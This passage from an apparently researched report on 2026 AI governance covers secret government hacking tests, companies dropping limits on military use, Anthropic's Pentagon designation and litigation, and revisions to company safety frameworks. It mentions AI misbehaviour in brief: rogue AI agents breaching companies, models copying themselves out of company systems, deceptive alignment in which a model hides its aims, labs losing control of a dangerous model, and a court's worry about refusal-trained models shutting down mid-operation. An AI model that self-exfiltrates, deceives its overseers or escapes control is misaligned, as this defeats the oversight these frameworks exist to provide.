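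The White House said on 3 August that the testing framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the measures or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The announcement came weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September.

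If a hacking benchmark were published, developers could train their models to do well on it and attackers could learn from it. But keeping it secret prevents outsiders from catching its mistakes. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu proposes having the assessments checked by federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. This would add an independent tester while keeping the benchmark secret.

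The Commerce Department's centre used to publish some of its test results but has stopped. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear political interference with the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence.

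The British institute has a larger budget but no guarantee of access. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would give the institute new models to test. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed an accord on AI safety. Each company would set up "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and have a board committee review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it may later make sense to turn the steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

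The accord changes who checks the companies, but an audit of controls is different from a test of a model. An auditor might confirm that a company runs its safety tests before every release and sends the results to the right people, but not judge whether the tests are hard enough to reveal a dangerous ability. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on 6 December that the companies had agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January.

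## Limits on military and surveillance use

If a company drops a limit on use, better testing can't replace it, because testing can establish how well a system works but not whether anyone should use it for a particular purpose. A limit on use bans a purpose. For example, a company might refuse to let customers track protesters with its face-recognition software. A rule about how the system is built might instead require the software to be equally accurate for people of every skin colour. Software that correctly identified everyone at a march would meet the accuracy rule, but using it to track the marchers would still break the ban.

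Google and OpenAI removed explicit limits on military use from their public policies. Anthropic kept two such limits in its negotiations with the Pentagon, which then labelled the company a national security risk.

### Google's list of 2018

Google set its limits in response to staff protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to end the company's involvement, and dozens resigned the following month, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google decided not to renew the contract, and days later, on 7 June, Pichai published the company's AI principles.

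Google set out seven objectives, which it called "concrete standards" for its research and products, and then four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm (where there was a material risk, Google would proceed only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed it);
- weapons, and anything else designed or used mainly to injure people or to contribute directly to injuring them;
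- tools that collect or use data for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
- technologies with a purpose that goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

These limits did not ban all military work. Google said it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The first limit was mostly a promise to weigh benefits against risks. The weapons ban depended on a technology's principal purpose, so Google could have argued that software for labelling objects in drone footage was meant for analysis rather than injury.

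Google was also the only judge of whether it complied. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai did not say how anyone would hold the company to its principles. A later copy of Google's *AI Principles* added under the four items that the list "may evolve" as the company gained experience.

### What replaced the list in 2025

In February 2025 Google removed from its *AI Principles* the list of applications it would not pursue. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported the change in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* after seeing screenshots of the earlier page. The new version has three headings (bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress) and does not name any application that the company rules out.

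| Subject | 2018 text | 2025 text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall harm | Where there is a material risk, proceed only if benefits substantially outweigh it | Develop and deploy where likely benefits substantially outweigh foreseeable risks | Relocation, with similar wording |
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy them | No mention | Removed |
| Surveillance | No technology for surveillance that violates accepted norms | No mention | Removed |
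| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes their accepted principles | Oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" them | Weakening |
| Explanations and appeal | "Appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal" | "Feedback mechanisms" | Explanations and appeal removed |
| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" | Weakening |
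| Testing | In appropriate cases, test in constrained environments and monitor after deployment | "Rigorous design, testing, monitoring, and safeguards" | Stronger wording, less detail |

Google kept most of its rules about how it builds AI and strengthened the language on testing. The largest losses were among the limits on how AI is used. In 2018, Google promised to refuse technologies whose purpose violated accepted principles of international law. It now promises procedures meant to keep its work within those principles. Google might turn down the same customers under either text, but outsiders can tell which ones it should turn down only from the 2018 wording.

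Removing explanations and appeal affects people with no connection to the military. Under the 2018 text, someone wrongly flagged for fraud by a Google system could expect a relevant explanation and a way to appeal, at least where Google thought these appropriate. The 2025 text offers only a way to give feedback.

Google replaced the whole document, so no older text keeps the bans in force, whereas Esper's 2020 memorandum still preserves the Pentagon's principles. Google therefore in effect rescinded the bans, although it never announced the change as a rescission.

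James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two senior executives, explained the company's reasons in the blog post *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that governments and standards bodies had since published common frameworks. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI and said they believed democracies should lead. They argued that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

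The argument about democracies supports dropping the weapons ban, since a democracy may need AI weapons to defend itself. It is a much weaker reason for dropping the surveillance ban, which covered only surveillance that breaks international norms. The common frameworks do not replace these bans. The NIST framework, which Google says it now uses for its annual report, is a method of managing risk and does not list forbidden purposes.

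Manyika and Hassabis did not mention the deleted list in their post. In a letter to the company, Senator Markey's office called the replacement language vague and said the closest the post came to acknowledging the change was a promise to "pursue AI responsibly".

Google said it would consider whether a project needed custom research or could rely on widely available, general-purpose technology. It had listed a similar factor in 2018, and the distinction fits what the company did next. *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* (Tom's Hardware), citing Bloomberg, reports that Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms in February 2026, after an internal ethics review. Two months later, Google agreed to supply its general-purpose Gemini models to the Pentagon's classified networks. Google may therefore still refuse some weapons work, but it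 no longer publishes a rule requiring it to.

### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

OpenAI had removed a broader ban a year before Google removed its own. Until 10 January 2024, the usage policy for customers of ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, "including" weapons development and "military and warfare", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The new version barred customers from using the service to harm themselves or others, and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example.

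An army that used ChatGPT to plan fuel deliveries for an air campaign would have broken the old rule, because that is warfare. Under the new rule, the army could say that it had neither developed nor used a weapon. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the change left room for OpenAI to support military operations that did not involve weapons "narrowly defined". Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, saw the emphasis shift from safety to legality. She noted that much weapons development and warfare is lawful, so a policy that requires only legal compliance would permit it.

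OpenAI did not announce the deletion and said it rewrote the page to make it clearer. A spokesman, Niko Felix, said the company wanted universal principles that people could easily remember, and declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. The company later gave Army Technology a more specific reason, which was that the old policies had left unclear whether "military" covered projects like its work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software.

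OpenAI's old wording could have stopped it from helping to protect a hospital's software if the project had a military sponsor. An exception for defensive cybersecurity would have solved that problem. OpenAI instead deleted the wording altogether, which also opened the way to military logistics, intelligence analysis and planning.

It is unclear how much OpenAI's old ban restrained anyone. In 2023 the company would not tell The Intercept whether it intended to enforce the ban. The Pentagon was also still hesitant about such models. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said that most available models were not yet mature enough to comply with the department's ethical principles.

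By 2026 OpenAI was negotiating limits directly with the Pentagon. On 27 February its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to deploy the company's models on classified networks. OpenAI listed three "red lines" that ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It also argued that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's.

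In the post quoted by The Intercept (2026), Altman instead described the limit on weapons as "human responsibility for the use of force", including for autonomous weapons. A commander who launches an autonomous drone is responsible for what it does, so the Pentagon could follow Altman's principle while doing what the red line forbids. Altman added that the Pentagon already "reflects" the company's principles in law and policy. But the Pentagon can rewrite its policy, and three months later Trump ordered it to rewrite the directive on autonomous weapons. A contract that relies on such a policy is stable only if it is tied to the version in force when it was signed.

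The Intercept objected that OpenAI had offered no proof that the limits would hold, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that the company's claim about surveillance appeared misleading "at best". Customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman later apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

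### How the "any lawful use" clause works

In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts include an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the Pentagon use a model for any purpose the law allows, even if the supplier's usage policy prohibits it.

Suppose an intelligence unit plans a classified project to buy Americans' location records from commercial data brokers and have a model assemble them into profiles of people's daily lives. If the contract includes the supplier's ban on mass domestic surveillance, the supplier can object, refuse to continue and perhaps sue. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the supplier can only argue that the project is illegal, and the government's lawyers decide that first. A court could overrule those lawyers, but only if somebody found out about the project and had the right to sue.

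In this example, the lawyers would probably approve. Legal experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) say that US law allows the authorities to buy such data and feed it to AI systems. The Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes do not prevent this, even though they might seem to prohibit mass surveillance of Americans.

The clause may also permit uses that violate the Pentagon's own rules. The human judgment standard is policy, not law, so using a weapon that failed it could arguably still count as lawful use. The supplier would then have no grounds to object under the contract.

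Google's April 2026 agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, which cites The Information. Nolan reports that the agreement also says the technology "is not intended" and "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons that lack adequate human oversight. Experts told her that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon.

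Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, thought the agreement also required Google to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. If so, the Pentagon could require Google to change a version of Gemini that refused to rank targets. By contrast, he thought OpenAI's contract seemed to rule out certain kinds of mass surveillance and did not appear to require the company to adjust its safeguards. But OpenAI has published only part of the contract, and Bullock warned that other clauses could undermine these assurances.

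More than 560 Google employees had signed an open letter against the deal by the time The Information reported it, and about a thousand had signed by early May. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, and called the result "shameful". This time Google did not back down, and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

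Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' position and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the agreement. Google also had less to lose by signing than in 2018, because OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms.

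### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic was the only one of these companies to refuse. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Late that year, they began negotiating how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

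The company had different reasons for the two limits. It said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection that could stop applying as models improve. It opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, which more capable models would make worse.

After the talks failed, Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label the company a "Supply-Chain Risk to National Security". Both gave their orders in social media posts that cited no legal authority (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, 2026). OpenAI announced its own agreement the same day.

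Formal letters dated 3 March followed. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the government had never before applied the supply chain risk designation to an American company. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two different statutes, according to its appeal brief.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
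|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge blocks it for the time being | 8 April: judges decline to pause it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: judge strikes it down as unlawful retaliation | 25 September: judges uphold it by 2 to 1 |

The Washington court declined to pause the designation even though it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). In June, the Defense Department reviewed the designation and kept it (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

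### The rulings of August and September 2026

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin called the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and an order by Hegseth that barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. She did not require anyone to buy Claude, and the ruling leaves the Pentagon free to reject a supplier whose terms it dislikes (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). But the government may not punish the supplier outside that transaction for refusing and for criticising the government in public.

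A month later, the appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about retaliation. In *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Reuters reported that the majority found the designation a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail. Judge Neomi Rao joined the opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

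Katsas's concern applies more to limits trained into a model than to limits written into a contract. A model trained to refuse certain requests might fail in the middle of an operation. A promise in a contract can't itself disable a model, although a supplier that believed the customer had broken the promise might withdraw its service.

Together, the rulings allow defence contractors to do other business with Anthropic, but not to use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The September ruling also gives other suppliers a strong reason to accept "any lawful use", because it treats a company's refusal to lift its limits as a possible security risk in itself. CCIA, a technology trade association, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and increases uncertainty for contractors.

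On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. On 20 November, with the petition still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remained in force in early December.

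### Who should decide what the military may do

The Trump administration accused Anthropic of trying to dictate military policy, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). During the negotiations, the Pentagon insisted on being free to make its own national security decisions, as Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban (2026) reported in *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart*.

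There is a serious democratic argument against letting AI companies set limits on military use. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can forbid a weapon or refuse to pay for it, but AI company executives are unelected and may change their minds for commercial reasons. If a few companies supply all the best models and each decides which missions to forbid, they could in effect set defence policy.

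Anthropic's lawyer answered at a hearing in May that the government could choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That is persuasive while the Pentagon has other suppliers, and by then at least six had accepted its terms. It would be less persuasive if all of them had refused, or if one company's model were far better than the rest. But the democratic argument only supports the government's right to choose another supplier, and penalising the one that refused needs further justification.

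The other reply is that the law has not kept up with what AI can do. Congress wrote the main surveillance statutes when an analyst needed days to assemble one person's scattered records, and the time this took protected most people. A model can now do the same work for millions of people. Lawfulness has therefore become a weaker limit without anyone voting to weaken it.

Congress has begun to respond with the Senate committee's draft defence bill of June 2026, which covers autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But the Arms Control Association found the bill's protections against surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic senators' proposals, and the House version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion.

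Companies are not necessarily the right ones to fill a gap in the law. Google and OpenAI kept their limits only as long as they wanted to, and the public had no say in the decision to drop them. But an "any lawful use" clause leaves the decision to officials rather than to voters or Congress. Until Congress legislates, those officials decide, often in secret, what existing law allows.

The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too slow and too large to run on a drone. The researcher worried more that companies that agree to these terms with the Pentagon for today's models would find it hard to tighten them once more capable systems arrive.

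## Company commitments to stop

The strictest limit AI companies publish on their own work is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or deploying a model if the safeguards it needs are not ready. Anthropic made the best-known one in 2023, and in February 2026 replaced it with promises that depend mostly on what its rivals do. In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already tied some of their safeguards to their rivals' behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic still both held back work on new models in 2026, though apparently no rule required Anthropic to do so.

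### How a safety framework works

Pause commitments usually appear in a company's safety framework. The company describes dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and tests its models against those thresholds. If a model reaches a threshold, or the company cannot rule this out, the company must put specified safeguards in place. The framework also covers what happens if those safeguards are not ready. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including any conditions for halting deployment and development.

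OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt further development when a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking, until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. At the lower "High" level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release. At Critical, it also needs them during development, since a model this capable could do damage before release.

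In early August 2026, OpenAI tested an upcoming model, Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, based on the results and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI tightened security, began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, and paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level.

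OpenAI therefore found the danger before release and acted on it, but it did not stop developing Astra altogether. Whether it should have stopped depends on two questions that OpenAI answered itself, namely whether a model that might be Critical counts as Critical and whether the controls it announced in August met a Critical standard.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more dangerous models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures in place to keep the risks acceptable.

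Version 2.2 included an exception to the commitment that let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Without such a rival, the default was to stop.

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
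| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause commitment and AI Safety Levels |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps the commitment; replaces prespecified tests with a general case that a model is far from a threshold; allows six months between full assessments instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the threshold for AI research in two; drops the promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
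| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaces the pause commitment; adds risk reports and a safety roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
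| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the threshold for automated research; narrows the group of staff who see fully unredacted risk reports |

Anthropic had loosened parts of the policy before it removed the pause commitment. When it issued version 2.0, Anthropic (2026) disclosed on its updates page that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It also doubled the interval between evaluations, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed testing. According to the critique *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, that version also dropped "containment", which includes stopping a model from copying itself out of the company's systems, and dealt only with security.

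In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before it applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time. It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that a few employees who might steal the model added little risk. That reason is plausible, but Anthropic still released the model under a standard it had just made easier to meet, so nobody found out whether it would have paused under the old one.

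On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later it issued *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter than the plans, but Anthropic writes in the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

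Two situations now oblige Anthropic to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

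If even one close rival has weak safeguards, neither obligation applies. This is probably the most dangerous situation. Under the old policy it was an exception that Anthropic might invoke, but now it is enough to remove the duty to delay. Anthropic must also have clear or strong evidence about its rivals before it is required to delay, so it has no such duty when the evidence is unclear.

The 2026 versions also added several duties:

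- Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, including its reasons for thinking the benefits of its models justify the risks.
- It must obtain an outside review of any report that covers a highly capable model and has redactions so heavy that readers cannot judge the conclusions. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company.
- Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals already pose.
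- It must keep a public roadmap of safety goals and report on its progress. Anthropic describes them as "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

The roadmap has had some effect. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed one goal in October, almost three months early. It built an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons safeguards and compared the system's results with those of outside bounty hunters. But Anthropic both set this goal and judged whether it had been met.

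### The threshold for automated research

Much now depends on when Anthropic counts a model as highly capable. Its two criteria are whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and whether AI has doubled the rate of AI progress.

In the policy's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for an effective increase of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, for an increase of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, since twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

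In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold concerns acceleration. If progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools kept it at ninefold, this would not cross the threshold under version 3.4. Yet by the policy's own measure, AI would have doubled the rate of progress, because two years of threefold progress would have happened in one (3 × 3 = 9). Anthropic argues that such a trend may continue at the same rate instead of accelerating out of control. The clarified threshold is reasonable for detecting a sudden takeoff, but it lets AI take over much of the company's research without triggering the rule.

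METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

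In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the British research centre GovAI valued the new reports and roadmap, although they still rely largely on the company's own reporting. It feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, though, it thought honesty about constraints was better than keeping commitments that a company would not follow in practice.

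That is the best defence of the rewrite. However, companies promise in advance to stop because stopping will be hardest to choose when a valuable model is nearly ready, and under the new policy Anthropic makes much of the decision at that point.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI issued its Preparedness Framework as a "beta" in December 2023. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in the policy archive AGORA, the framework limited both deployment and development based on a model's risk. OpenAI scored models from low to critical after accounting for safeguards. It could release a model only if it scored medium or below, and continue developing one only if it scored high or below.

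The company replaced this text in April 2025 with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), which tracks three areas of capability.

| Risk area | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked, in the same category as biological and chemical ones | A research topic without formal thresholds |
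| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Tracked |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Removed |
| Autonomy | Tracked as "model autonomy" | AI self-improvement is tracked; autonomous replication and long-range autonomy are research topics |

OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its safety framework attracted the most attention. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI would no longer assess the risk of mass manipulation under the framework before release. The company would instead handle it through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. The consequence is weaker, since a usage rule applies to customers after release and gives the company no reason to hold a model back.

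The new criteria help explain why mass persuasion was removed. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that the framework covers only specific dangers that are, among other things, plausible, severe and measurable. Mass persuasion fits these criteria badly because it is hard to measure, though a danger that is hard to measure may still be serious.

Version 2 also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old exception. Requiring stronger safeguards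 than a rival's only partly guards against a race to the bottom, because several companies could each stay slightly ahead of the most careless one while all of them lowered their standards.

The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate", especially on the danger of misaligned models. It credited OpenAI with taking that danger seriously inside the company as well as after release. Its main complaint was that OpenAI had not said how certain the company needed to be that its safeguards worked.

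OpenAI has since added a separate document on how it meets legal requirements, such as California's. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In August 2026 the company announced that it would revise that framework too (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The day before, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) had relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed.

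### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework. Google DeepMind lists four versions on its website.

| Version | Published | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | "Critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Ways to detect and monitor deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims; a procedure for deciding on deployment safeguards |
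| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | A level for harmful manipulation; a more detailed risk assessment |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | "Tracked capability levels"; stronger security against misuse; a governance section and a glossary |

Google began tracking harmful manipulation as a risk five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. The two companies build similar products, so the technology alone does not explain the difference. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google also extended safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Internal uses matter because a model that helps write its successor can do harm without being released to the public.

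Google's framework has grown, but it has never contained a firm promise to stop development or deployment. In version 1.0, Google wrote that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, it would either put deployment or development on hold or introduce additional protocols. In version 2.0, it added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on other companies adopting similar ones. It also presented some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, arguing that they do little for society if only one company follows them. Anthropic used much the same reasoning a year later.

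*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, judged the latest version of the framework an improvement, especially for its tracked levels and its new security standard covering insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Anthropic had reduced its own security commitments on insiders in 2025. The analysis also found the governance section thin and noted that Google still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

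### Does a pause achieve nothing if rivals continue?

All three companies have used some form of the argument that pausing alone would benefit their rivals. Anthropic argues in version 3.4 that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company argued in June 2026 that a pause by a single lab would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going.

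The argument depends on rivals continuing. They probably would during a long pause, since no law would make them stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better individually by not cooperating. But the companies help create this problem, because if each reserves the right to proceed because the others might, each gives the others a reason to do the same.

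Rivals may also be more willing to slow down than the argument suggests. In July 2026, staff at several leading labs signed a petition asking the US to support an international effort to pace automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress." On this view, the world needs a way to check that everyone has slowed down, and a company could promise to help build one while keeping its own pause commitment. Anthropic said in June that it planned to work on such systems. OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules instead of companies acting alone (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

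Another assumption is that rivals are close behind. A company with a one-year lead can spend six months on safeguards and still be ahead. Anthropic accepts this, which is why it promises to delay when it has a clear lead. But companies keep their unreleased models secret, and Anthropic admits that it often won't know whether it has one.

The most doubtful assumption is that one company's pause does not reduce the total risk. Whether it does depends on the kind of danger. If criminals who want help making a weapon can get it from a rival's unprotected model, withholding one more model achieves little. Accidents inside a lab are different because each lab adds its own risk. Suppose three companies each have an independent 2 percent chance this year of losing control of a dangerous model. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 percent. If one company pauses and the other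 two continue, the chance falls by almost a third, to 1 − 0.98², or about 4.0 percent. Some of that gain would disappear if the rivals took more risks to exploit their lead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a leading company can pull the others towards better safety practices. But he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If both concessions are right, a leader that paused would slow the field somewhat and keep part of its influence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence while also encouraging them to be safer, and that its own standards are "woefully inadequate".

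The argument is therefore strongest against a long pause when close rivals are careless and the danger is misuse by customers, and much weaker against a short pause to fix a company's own security. Even in the strongest case, it supports an exception for when rivals are careless, which Anthropic's old policy already had. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

### Has any company stopped?

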